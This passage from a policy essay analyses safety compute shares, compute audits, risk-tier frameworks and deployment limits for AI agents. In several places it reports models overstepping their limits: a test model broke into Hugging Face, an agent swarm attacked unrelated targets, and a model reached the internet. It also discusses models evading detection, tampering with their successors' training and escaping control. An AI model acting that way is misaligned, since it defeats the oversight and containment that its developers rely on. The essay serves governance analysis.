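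### Gan's model of who should pay, and when

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks where extra safety compute should come from and when a company should spend it. Gan models a single developer over 18 months, during which AI advances from automating programming to outperforming top human experts. At the start, 50% of compute goes to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Total compute doubles every six months.

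The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. The hazard is the chance per month that this happens if it hasn't happened already:

hazard = (state risk + step risk × pace of progress) × exp(−S)

State risk builds up for as long as people run models at a given level of capability, because every month brings new opportunities for misuse or for a model to act against its developer's intentions. Step risk comes with each gain in capability, however long the gain takes, because training a stronger model is itself dangerous. Adding 0.69 to S, the stock of safety knowledge, halves all later hazard.

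Slower progress therefore prolongs exposure to state risk and does not change step risk, but it gives safety knowledge more time to build up before the most dangerous models arrive.

Safety knowledge grows each month in proportion to

0.5 + 0.5 × √(s / 5%)

where s is the share of compute that goes to safety. Half of the learning at the starting share needs no dedicated compute, since a company also learns by studying the models it has deployed. The other half has diminishing returns. Doubling the share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by about a fifth, and nearly tripling it to 14.8% speeds it up by 36%.

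In the model, a regulator tries to make the catastrophe as unlikely as possible while limiting how much service customers lose. In the main case, customers can lose at most 11.5% of the value they would otherwise have received during the 18 months, or about two months' worth. The results below are for the case where all the extra safety compute comes from customers and capability research keeps its 50%.

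| Allocation in Gan's model | Safety share | Customer share | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| Constant higher share | 14.8% | 35.2% | 58% |
| High share first, then back to 5% | 25.8%, then 5% | 24.2%, then 45% | 52% |
| Twelve stages | over a third, falling to 5% | rises as the safety share falls | 51% |

Customers lose the same amount under each of the last three allocations, so the further fall from 58% to 51% comes from timing alone. Safety knowledge that a company gains early protects it for the rest of the period. Customers also lose less by giving up compute early, because there is less of it and the models it runs are worse. In the two-stage version, the company returns to a 5% safety share when AI is 30% of the way to its final capability level.

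This is a reason not to keep the share constant, although a constant share still achieves most of the reduction. Front-loading would be wrong if safety research became much more productive as models improved, for example because researchers need strong models to study. In Gan's model, productivity would have to more than triple over the 18 months before investing later could be better than investing early.

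Extra safety compute can also come from capability research. Each percentage point taken from research delays the final level of capability by 0.11 months. Because the delay leaves more time for safety knowledge to grow, a point taken from research reduces hazard 25% more than a point taken from customers. But customers then wait longer for better models and for the compute that the company can release to them once capability research is finished.

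The better source of compute for safety depends on how much of that released compute customers could use immediately. If they can use all of it, taking compute from customers removes about a third more hazard per unit of lost service than slowing research does. If they can use none of it, slowing research removes about a third more. When research starts with more than 64% of compute, slowing it removes more hazard per unit of lost service in both cases, because losing one percentage point from a larger research share causes less delay. Anthropic's 73% exceeds that threshold, although it includes free users and internal use. On these figures, more compute for safety should come from capability research rather than customers.

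These probabilities are not forecasts, because they depend on two judgments from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. One is that the risk starts at 75%. The other is that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce it to 40%, which Gan uses to set the productivity of safety research. The model also assumes that the danger ends when AI reaches the final level. If the starting risk is 25% instead, and the effect of the pause is scaled to match, the twelve-stage allocation reduces the risk to 14%.

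Both versions cut the total hazard over the whole period by about half. That reduction follows from the assumed productivity of safety research, and the starting probability only determines how many percentage points it equals. Like Jones's estimate for society, Gan's model therefore lacks a measurement of how much danger an extra unit of safety work removes. It is more useful for comparing sources and timing than for picking a percentage.

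### Effort, results and relabelled work

A company that puts its whole safety budget into a method that doesn't work can meet any minimum share as fully as one that finds a good method. Some of the best safeguards would also barely count toward the share. Taking away an agent's permission to send money uses almost no compute, but it prevents all the losses the agent could cause by sending money.

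A fixed share may also provide less protection over time. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that AI may speed up capability research more than safety research, because safety is harder to measure. An AI system that improves code can check whether the code runs faster, but it is much harder to check whether a model has stopped misbehaving or has learned to hide it. If capability research became five times as productive and safety research twice as productive, a constant split of compute would leave safety further behind every month. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies compare the two rates of progress and track how they distribute compute.

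The more obvious problem is that a quota gives companies a reason to relabel borderline projects as safety work. Many projects are borderline. For example, training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it less likely to delete the wrong files, and also makes it a better product. In Gan's model, such spillovers into capability are the main reason a rule fixed in advance can turn out badly.

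To avoid the classification problem, Lifland and colleagues would let a company count compute towards its safety minimum only if it published all the code and results, with limited exceptions. The company would then gain little from labelling capability research as safety work, because competitors could copy it. Outsiders could also spot blatant violations. But publishing a method that improves both safety and capabilities would help every competitor build more capable models. Some safety research is also dangerous to publish, such as a working attack on a deployed model, so the choice of exceptions would matter a great deal.

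Dean and Larsen use a stricter definition, counting compute as capability work if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. This makes it harder to relabel capability work as safety work, but it also puts a lot of useful safety research under the cap. They admit that a precise definition is difficult and that many edge cases remain.

### How an audit would work

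Dean and Larsen propose a procedure for checking how a company uses its compute:

1. The company logs every job that runs on its chips, with the chip type, the time and the person or account responsible. Research jobs also need their code and data on file, and if an agent started a job, the log identifies the agent.
2. The company converts hours on different chips into a common unit. AI classifiers and human reviewers then sort the jobs into capability work and other work, and the company estimates how much compute sat idle.
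3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It also describes a random sample of, say, 30 projects that it did not count as capability work. Larger projects are more likely to be in the sample.
4. An independent auditor verifies the disclosure.

The random sample would be good at catching large-scale relabelling. If a tenth of the compute outside the capability category really belonged in it, a sample of 30 would include at least one mislabelled project 96% of the time. If only 2% were mislabelled, the chance would be 45%. Both figures hold only if the auditor recognises a mislabelled project from its description, which a careful company could make difficult.

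Dean and Larsen think this basic version is too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies would then have strong reasons to cheat. A company could run capability research on outside compute that never enters its logs, or classify the research as something else. Some of this could happen without deliberate lying, as staff learn which descriptions keep a project out of the restricted category. Dean and Larsen want the disclosures to carry legal liability, for instance by including them in a company's financial reports. They argue that, with additional measures, an audit could limit the error to about 6% even under heavy pressure to cheat, though this figure is a design estimate rather than a trial result.

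Whether an error of 6% is acceptable depends on the rule being audited. In Dean and Larsen's example of a company that isn't slowing down, capability work takes 66% of compute, and safety and other non-capability research takes 4%. If the error means six percentage points of total compute, an auditor could easily confirm a cut in capability work from 66% to 20%, but could not tell whether the company spent 4% on safety or nothing. Audits this imprecise therefore suit a cap on capability research, or a high minimum such as 25%, better than a small safety quota.

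Checking Anthropic's published share would be a smaller task. According to Park, outsiders would need the company's category definitions and would have to rerun its classifier on a random sample of jobs. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access to internal data so they can monitor such figures.

The auditing system could be useful even if nobody adopts a minimum share. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that almost any limit on AI research depends on such an auditing system, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on compute that nobody monitors.

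### Why a research share does not follow agents

Reserving a share of research compute for safety suits fixed-cost safeguards such as alignment training, but that share does not depend directly on what happens after release. Park reports that about 30,000 agents were active at once on Anthropic's most widely used internal platform in August 2026. Anthropic could have run 3,000 or 300,000 and still reported that safety took 6% of research compute. It tracks oversight of those agents separately, with measures such as the fraction of their actions that pass through a monitor.

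Most companies that deploy agents do no AI research, so a minimum research share would not apply to them. They could instead reserve a share of what they spend on running agents. That amount would grow with deployment volume, since more actions use more compute, but it would not reflect tool access. For example, an agent needs about as much compute to pay a $50,000 invoice as to pay a $50 one.

Such a rule can leave the illustrative firm spending about half of what it should on safety. Suppose the firm reserves a share of its running costs that gives it the right safety budget at the start, $3,200 a day. It then connects its agents to systems where an error costs five times as much. The agents take no more actions, so running costs and the safety budget stay the same, while expected harm before the new safeguards rises from $10,000 to $50,000 a day. Under the exponential curve from the expected-harm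 calculation, the firm should now spend about $6,400 a day, which would leave $2,000 of expected harm a day, compared with $10,000 under the fixed share.

If the firm had instead kept the same tools and taken thirty times as many actions, its safety budget would have risen thirtyfold, to about $97,000 a day, while the best budget on the same curve is about $10,000. The gap would be smaller if the firm relied on per-action safeguards.

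## Tying required controls to risk tiers

A tiered rule sorts systems into a few tiers by how much harm they could do and requires a set of controls for each. Unlike a rule that reserves a share of running costs for safety, a tiered rule can require more controls when a firm gives an agent the power to move money, because the new permission can put the agent in a higher tier. Compliance is also fairly easy to check, because it is easier to find out whether a company tested an agent against hidden instructions than whether it estimated expected harm correctly. Companies also know which controls the next tier will require, so they can start building them early.

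Tying controls to risk tiers depends on setting sensible boundaries between the tiers and assigning each system to the right one. Safety engineers have decades of experience with this problem.

### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508, first published in 1998, is an international standard for electronic systems that keep machinery safe, such as an automatic valve that shuts down a chemical reactor when the pressure gets too high. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), each requiring a failure rate about ten times lower than the level before.

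| Level | Safeguards needed at most once a year: chance of failing when needed | Safeguards in frequent or constant use: chance of a dangerous failure per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

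Engineers assign a level by comparing how often an accident would happen without the safeguard with how often they could tolerate it. Suppose the pressure in a reactor surges once every 20 years, and each surge would cause an explosion if nothing stopped it. If the company tolerates one explosion in 10,000 years, the safeguard may fail in at most one surge out of 500, which calls for SIL 2. If the company then runs the reactor harder and a surge comes every two years, the limit becomes one in 5,000, which calls for SIL 3. A tenfold increase in dangerous events raises the required level by one, so the tier accounts for how heavily the system is used.

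The checks on a busy agent are in constant use, so the hourly column fits them better. The illustrative firm's one serious uncaught error every five days is about 0.008 an hour, more than 800 times the SIL 1 limit. The standard is mainly for accidents that can injure or kill people, and a firm that risks mistaken payments doesn't need to meet it. But an hourly limit is useful for agents because it accounts for volume. If the firm's agents take thirty times as many actions, each action has to be thirty times safer for the firm to stay at the same level.

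Testing alone can't easily confirm the lowest failure rates, so at higher levels the standard also recommends stricter development methods and requires assessors to be more independent. Another person may be enough at SIL 1, but at SIL 4 the assessor must come from a separate organisation.

### Developers' capability thresholds

AI developers assign models to risk tiers mostly by what the models can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It addresses severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is High if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws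 in many well-defended critical systems without human help. A High model needs strong safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development.

These definitions treat autonomy and tool use as part of the model's ability. Under one version of the Critical biological threshold, a model qualifies if somebody could connect it to laboratory equipment and have it make a dangerous biological agent on its own. The rating therefore reflects what the model could do with powerful tools, and it stays the same whether a customer's agent can access a calculator or a whole company network. OpenAI lists the ability to act for long periods without direction only as a research category. If a model has this ability and a High or Critical rating, the company requires a report on its safeguards against misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that its developer did not intend. The framework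 mentions deployment volume once, where it requires such safeguards before "large-scale internal deployment" of a model rated High in cybersecurity. It doesn't define "large-scale" numerically, and the number of customers or runs doesn't affect a model's rating.

Ignoring deployment volume makes some sense for weapons risks, because a single user with a capable enough model could cause a catastrophe. It makes less sense for errors or sabotage by agents, because each additional run is another chance for one to occur.

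In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the company's first Critical model, which can find and exploit new flaws in many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access". OpenAI's framework had not yet specified any safeguards for that level and only required the company to halt development until it had specified them. Concern about Astra contributed to the training pause in August. Unless a tier specifies controls, a developer can't start building them before a model reaches that tier, and so loses one of the main advantages of having tiers.

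OpenAI's newer rules take more account of how people use a model. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), the company requires the new monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and evaluations that involve tools, on models at least as capable as one called Sol. For Astra, the monitoring covers every use with tools. The requirement therefore depends on both capability and tool access. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company is also rewriting the framework, most of which dates from December 2023, to reflect the environments in which its models operate.

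OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets Californian and European law. It starts from a lower level of harm, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, and gives loss of control its own three tiers. A model in the middle tier works about as well as a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection. One in the top tier can work alone for long periods, and monitoring can't rule out that it is escaping human control. Autonomy counts for more here than in the older framework, although OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory.

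Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) goes further by setting "capability or usage" thresholds. There are four, in version 3.4, which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on December 2:

- help with known chemical or biological weapons
- help with new ones
- misaligned AI in high-stakes settings
- AI that automates research in important fields, including AI itself

The threshold for misaligned AI is close to a measure of exposure. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and at least a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. A company could therefore cross it by giving an existing model more access and more work, without training a new one. Anthropic expects this threshold to matter first inside AI companies, where a model could tamper with its successors' training or with evidence about its own safety.

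Anthropic has largely stopped attaching fixed controls to its tiers. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy specified the safeguards required at each level of ability and committed the company to pausing if it couldn't put them in place in time. The current version instead recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that the risk is low, which is more flexible than a checklist but much harder for an outsider to check. For misaligned AI, that argument may at first rest mainly on what the model cannot do, and later on monitoring, restricted access and evidence about its behaviour. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify which tests will show that a model has crossed a risk threshold, or which safeguards will be enough. It does not promise to follow its own recommendations if competitors don't, because if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones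 might determine how fast AI develops. It also concedes that companies may disagree widely about what counts as a good risk assessment.

The research threshold shows how much judgment can go into a tier. Anthropic meets it if the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress, plausibly because of automated research. In a filing on November 10, 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold based on its expectations, not on what it had seen from current models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that a document from the day before had said Anthropic's newest released model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research, but an outsider would find it hard to check either.

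Presgraves (2026), in *The Autonomous Agency Scale*, objects that OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks don't grade autonomy below the point where it becomes dangerous. This is largely right about OpenAI's older framework. The paper's description of Anthropic's policy is out of date, but even the current version sets a single threshold for misaligned AI, with no steps leading up to it. Neither framework gives a deployer much help in choosing between daily and hourly checks on an ordinary agent.

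### What the EU AI Act counts

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". They must evaluate the model, including by attacking it, and they must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and tampering. The law presumes that a model has the necessary "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below that line, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the law:

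- the number of parameters, the adjustable values that a model learns in training
- the quality or size of the training data
- the amount of computation used for training
- the types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- benchmarks and evaluations of the model's capabilities, including its autonomy, its scalability and "the tools it has access to"
- its reach in the EU market, which the law presumes to be high once the model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU
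- the number of registered end-users

Autonomy, tools and a rough measure of volume therefore all count, but the annex gives no weights and sets no threshold for end-users or autonomy. The number of users is also a poor proxy for the number of agent runs, since a business counts once however many agents it runs. The designation applies to the model, so it doesn't change when a particular customer connects an agent to its payment system.

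### Government guidance for deployers

Two sets of government guidance from 2026 address the deployer's decisions more directly. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI asks organisations to assess an agent before deploying it. Errors are more likely if the agent has more autonomy or a more complex task, and they can do more damage if it can reach sensitive data or outside systems, or make irreversible changes. The organisation should then restrict the agent's tools and permissions and decide which actions need human approval.

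In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and allied agencies in countries such as Australia and the United Kingdom similarly advise organisations to start with low-risk tasks, give agents only the access they need, and expand gradually.

Both documents are advisory, and neither gives a formula for assigning an agent to a tier based on its features. Each organisation sets its own boundaries between tiers.

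### Scoring an agent

Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, do propose a formula, which they designed for banks:

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

I is the worst harm a wrong output could cause, scored from 1 to 10. A is autonomy, scored from 1 (a person approves every action) to 5 (nobody reviews individual actions). T is the total score of the agent's tools, capped at 20. A tool scores 0.5 if it only reads internal data, 1 if it reads an outside service, 2.5 if it makes reversible changes, and 5 if it makes irreversible changes, such as a wire transfer. An agent is in Tier 1, the strictest, if R is at least 28.5, and in Tier 2 if R is at least 15.2 but below 28.5.

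One of their 17 example agents prepares reports on a bank's capital. It has an impact of 10 and an autonomy of 4, which means that it refers exceptions to a person but nobody reviews its routine actions. Without tools, it would score 0.6 × 40 = 24, enough for Tier 2. Its actual tool score is 12.5, which it could get from two irreversible tools and one reversible one. Adding such tools one at a time has the following effect:

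| Tools | T | R | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 24.0 | 2 |
| One reversible | 2.5 | 25.0 | 2 |
| One reversible, one irreversible | 7.5 | 27.0 | 2 |
| One reversible, two irreversible | 12.5 | 29.0 | 1 |
| One reversible, three irreversible | 17.5 | 31.0 | 1 |
| One reversible, four or more irreversible | 20 | 32.0 | 1 |

Adding a second irreversible tool moves the agent into Tier 1. It then needs tests against hidden instructions, tests of extreme values in every tool call, and at least 500 samples of its written reasoning, compared with 200 in Tier 2. The bank could lower the score back to 23.0 by having a person review the agent's logs every day, which reduces A to 3. For this agent, one step of autonomy adds as much to the score as three irreversible tools.

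The cap on T is meant to stop harmless tools from dominating the score. Another example agent indexes documents with 60 read-only tools. Adding its tool points to I × A would give it 32, but with the cap it scores 9.2 and stays in Tier 3. Narayanan and Nagaraj prove that tool points by themselves cannot reach the Tier 2 line, but this does not support their conclusion that the breadth of an agent's tools alone can never raise its tier. An agent that is already near a line can easily cross it by adding tools, and seven of the 17 agents would be in a lower-risk tier without their tool points. If the capital reporter had only internal read-only tools, adding a 23rd would raise its score from 28.4 to 28.6 and move it into Tier 1. With only two irreversible tools, it would score 28.0 and stay in Tier 2, although most banks would worry far more about two tools that can send money than about 23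 that read dashboards.

The formula also leaves out deployment volume. T counts the tools the agent has registered, not how often it uses them, so the score is the same whether the agent runs ten times a day or ten million times.

*AURA* (Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025) scores each action instead of the whole agent. A language model rates the action's risk from 0 to 1 on several dimensions, such as privacy or fairness, and the score is the weighted average of these ratings, multiplied by 100. In one example set of bands, the system approves actions below 30 automatically, applies safeguards between 30 and 60, and refers anything higher to a person. A new tool therefore has no effect on the controls until the agent uses it, and an agent that gains the power to send money can keep reading files as freely as before.

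This scheme's weakness is that averaging can dilute a serious risk. Suppose a wire transfer rates 0.9 for financial loss and 0.1 on four other dimensions, all with equal weight. Its score is 26, and the system approves it without asking anyone. Satta Chiris and Mishra also calculate how concentrated the risk is, and recommend reviewing outliers that a low average hides. This transfer would score 64 out of 100 for concentration, but the sample rule for automatic approval uses only the average. The scheme also ignores volume, so a thousand transfers that score 26 each would all be approved.

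### Jumps at the boundaries

The most obvious objection to tiers is that the required effort jumps at each threshold and stays flat in between. The capital reporter's 23rd dashboard hardly changes the danger but triggers a new set of tests, while a trading agent that scores 35.2 faces the same requirements as one that scores 28.5. Companies also have a reason to understate their ratings. If a manager rates the capital reporter's impact at 9 instead of 10, its score is 26.6 and it falls into a lower tier. Narayanan and Nagaraj would have the chief risk officer countersign each rating, which helps only if that officer is willing to overrule business managers.

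The jumps in required spending between tiers may cost little if the tiers track expected harm. With c at $2,000 on the exponential curve from the expected-harm calculation, the best budget rises by about $4,600 a day for every tenfold rise in harm. If each tier spans a tenfold range of harm, much like the SILs, equal steps in required spending therefore follow that curve closely. Suppose one tier covers every deployment with between $10,000 and $100,000 of expected harm a day and requires each to spend $5,500 a day. Compared with its own best budget, the least dangerous deployment loses about $900 a day and the most dangerous about $2,000. Those losses may be reasonable in exchange for a rule that an inspector can check.

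Putting a system in the wrong tier can do far more harm. In 2026, during testing, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to Constantin, nobody was monitoring the model because the company had underestimated what it could do. When controls depend on a rating, a rating that is too low removes them where they matter most. OpenAI partly addresses this by treating test results as a lower bound on a model's ability, and says it has applied stricter tiers when it could not rule out that a model belonged in them. This helps only if the company suspects that its rating may be wrong.

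### Multiplying ranks

A deeper problem with scores such as I × A is that the autonomy levels are ranks. Level 4 means more autonomy than level 2, but not necessarily twice as much, so multiplying by the level can give an order that depends on which numbers were chosen as labels. Suppose one agent has an impact of 9 and an autonomy of 2, and another has 4 for both. The first scores higher, 18 to 16. If the five autonomy levels are relabelled 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, which keeps them in the same order, the first agent still scores 18 but the second scores 32, so their order reverses.

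For now the weights are judgments, because Narayanan and Nagaraj used a simulated inventory and so can't test whether agents in higher tiers cause more harm. Defenders can reply that the score only needs to sort agents roughly, and that a bank can adjust the weights until the results match its experience. Narayanan and Nagaraj say that a real bank should calibrate their cap on tool points with operating data.

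Safety integrity levels suggest a better way to define risk tiers, because each step represents a factor of ten in a measurable rate. If each step in frequency and each step in severity also represented a tenfold increase, a firm could add the two ranks to estimate roughly how large the expected harm is. The firm would have to estimate frequency and severity, which many supporters of tiers hoped to avoid, but only to within a factor of ten.

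### Many small deployments

Suppose that 1,000 firms each run an agent on the same model, and each agent has an expected harm of $500 a day. Each deployment belongs in the lowest tier, and with a c of $2,000, none of the firms should buy its own safeguards. But across all the firms, the expected harm is $500,000 a day. If the developer could halve that by spending $50,000 a day on better training, it would prevent $250,000 of harm a day, five times the cost, yet no deployment's tier would require that training.

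Narayanan and Nagaraj deal with part of this problem by mapping which agents depend on which others. In their simulation, when the trading agent fails its test, the system blocks the six agents that rely directly or indirectly on that agent's output and leaves the other ten running. But the map shows only where one agent uses another, so it would not connect two agents that share a faulty model but exchange nothing. It also doesn't add up small risks.

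Tiers based on total use would fill the gap. A developer would face stricter requirements as more agents ran on its model, even if each deployment stayed small. The EU's criteria partly do this by counting business users, but agent actions would be a better measure. The developer is usually best placed to count them, since calls to its model normally pass through its own servers or a cloud company's. Nobody has the full count for models that anyone can download and run privately.

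## Limiting autonomy and deployment to what the safety evidence supports

Under the expected-harm rule, fixed shares and risk tiers, a firm mostly starts from a planned deployment and works out how much safety effort the deployment needs. It can also start from the safety it has achieved and work out how much autonomy, tool access and volume that allows. The main drawback of this second approach is that the firm forgoes some use of its agents.

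Solving the basic formula for volume gives

allowed actions per day = tolerable harm per day / (error chance × average cost of an error)

Suppose the illustrative firm has already expanded to 6 million actions and $1.5 million of expected harm a day. It can't make its model more accurate, and it will accept only the original $10,000 a day, so it has to cut expected harm by a factor of 150.

| What the firm changes | Actions it can allow per day |
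|---|---|
| Volume only | 40,000 |
| Volume, and a person approves each action and stops nine in ten of the remaining errors | 400,000 |
| Volume, and it disconnects the agents from the costlier systems | 200,000 |
| All three | 2 million |
| Tool access only | 6 million, if the average serious error costs no more than about $1,700 |

If the firm only cut volume, it would have to run fewer actions than the 200,000 it ran before expanding, because each error now costs five times as much. Human approval would allow ten times as many actions as cutting volume alone, but 400,000 approvals a day would take about 140 full-time reviewers.

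Restricting access prevents more harm per blocked action when a small share of actions accounts for most of the harm. Suppose 5% of the actions touch payment systems, where an error costs $4.05 million, and errors elsewhere cost $50,000, so the average error still costs $250,000. Blocking that 5% cuts expected harm from $1.5 million to $285,000 a day, while cutting all activity by 5% would save only $75,000 a day.

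Under the expected-harm rule, the firm might not cut anything. Each action carries 25 cents of expected harm, so if an action is worth a dollar to society, all 6 million should go ahead. The case for a limit is strongest when the firm can't trust the 25-cent estimate. If its tests show only that errors are rarer than 1 in 100,000, the same limit allows 4,000 actions a day, and better evidence would let the firm allow more without changing the agent.

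### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, oppose building such agents no matter how much they are tested. They rank systems by how much of a program the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At successive levels above that, the model chooses between paths, picks tools, and decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest level, a fully autonomous agent writes and runs new code.

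Mitchell and colleagues review the benefits and risks of agents for 14 values, including privacy, safety and efficiency. Some benefits grow with autonomy, since an agent that needs less guidance can help with more tasks, but so do most of the risks. At lower levels of autonomy, developers control the code that the agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code can create unforeseen security holes and may be able to override human control. Mitchell and colleagues find no clear benefit that would justify this level of autonomy, and recommend semi-autonomous systems instead.

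They also point to a false alarm in 1980, when US computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were approaching. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared separate warning systems and discovered the mistake. The example is a good argument for human approval of irreversible actions, but a weaker argument against agents that write code.

The review shows that risks rise with autonomy but doesn't measure how fast, so the conclusion depends heavily on the claim that full autonomy has no clear benefit. That claim is hard to defend under the definition in the paper's table of levels, where any system that creates and runs new code is fully autonomous. This would include ordinary coding agents, which are clearly useful. Elsewhere the paper defines full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints". This is easier to defend, but the argument then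 depends on whether the constraints hold. The OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment in 2026 was supposed to be under such constraints, and it broke into Hugging Face, the company where all four authors had worked on the paper.

### Amodei's case for pacing

Anthropic's chief executive also wants a limit, but on how quickly models become more capable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since the summer because it increasingly helps to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second is that in the Hugging Face incident, a swarm of agents attacked targets unrelated to their task. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions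 of dollars in damage.

Under pacing, as Amodei defines it, training continues, but companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. The essay sets out three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government support where competition law stands in the way.
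3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei thinks that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time could not act coherently or deceive anyone, so studying them would have revealed little about the dangers. Current models are much better subjects for research, and an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

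In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026), Amodei still calls a complete stop infeasible and undesirable. His reasons are that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that people would lose large benefits, and that he believes companies can build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe companies could not do so.

The second essay proposes five principles for legislation. According to Parekh (2026), in a newsletter post about the essay titled *AI*, the last would set capability thresholds that block a model's training or deployment unless safety and security have improved to match. Another principle would require a waiting period before a significantly more capable model could help improve later ones. Amodei suggests an initial period of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend.

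Anthropic has adopted, as an experiment, a 14-day wait during which safety and security teams can use the new model. The company has also postponed the start of its next model's main training phase from November to January at the earliest, and paused general releases of new frontier models until its systems for detecting misuse improve. The release pause fits this position most closely, because it makes further deployment depend on better safeguards. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the delay does not affect the models customers already have.

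Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, objects that a 14-day wait per generation is far too short. If AI is six generations from escaping human control, the waits add up to only 84 days. By the same arithmetic, waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, close to the year or two that Amodei hopes for. Both totals assume that progress stops during each wait, but people and older models would keep working, so the real delay would be shorter.

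### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI stopped parts of its work several times in 2026. It attributes its August changes to the Hugging Face breach and early evidence that its Astra model might be Critical in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) covers the first restrictions on Astra, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) covers the September pause.

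| Date | Trigger | What stopped | Requirement or change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right after the Hugging Face breach | The breach | Research runs of frontier models that could execute code or use tools with internet access | OpenAI checked each workload before it resumed, and some needed changes |
| From August 7 | OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical | Astra work that fell short of stricter security requirements | The work had to move to environments that met them, starting with safety and alignment research |
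| Two weeks, announced August 18 | Both developments, and rapid progress in research | Reinforcement learning on the newest models intended for release | OpenAI strengthened and attacked its own research environments, and extended its monitoring |
| Still on hold on August 18 | The same | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller runs had to test the safeguards and provide more evidence of alignment |
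| September 20 to October 1 | A research model gained limited internet access | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | Frontier training now runs without live internet access |

Fortune reports that OpenAI had never before paused development for safety reasons. The company says that meeting the new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gives a figure only for monitoring.

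The pauses show that a large developer can stop valuable work when its safeguards fall behind, but also that it may stop late. Before the breach, OpenAI did not monitor every training run that used tools, so its models already had more freedom than its safeguards justified. A month after the company announced its August pause, a model reached the internet again.

Since then, OpenAI has required a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. It also requires safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The same burden of proof applies to monitoring alerts. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

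Companies can draw very different conclusions from similar evidence. In August, Anthropic argued that it didn't need to pause as long as its safeguards held, and pointed to a 186-page risk report, according to The Next Web. By the end of November it was delaying its next model, though it said no incident had prompted the delay. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and notes that Anthropic is winning the race its CEO, Dario Amodei, wants to slow. Amodei's outside evaluators partly address this concern, but they have limited power unless somebody can act on their findings.

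### Expanding in stages

Most deployers don't need to decide how fast AI should advance, and can give an agent more freedom as its record grows. Utah is trying this with medical prescriptions. In a pilot that began on October 5, 2026, an AI system from the company Nolla Health can prescribe acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. *Becker's Hospital Review*, in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), describes three stages of supervision:

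1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient gets it.
2. From then until the 500th patient, a physician reviews every decision afterwards.
3. After that, a physician checks a sample each week.

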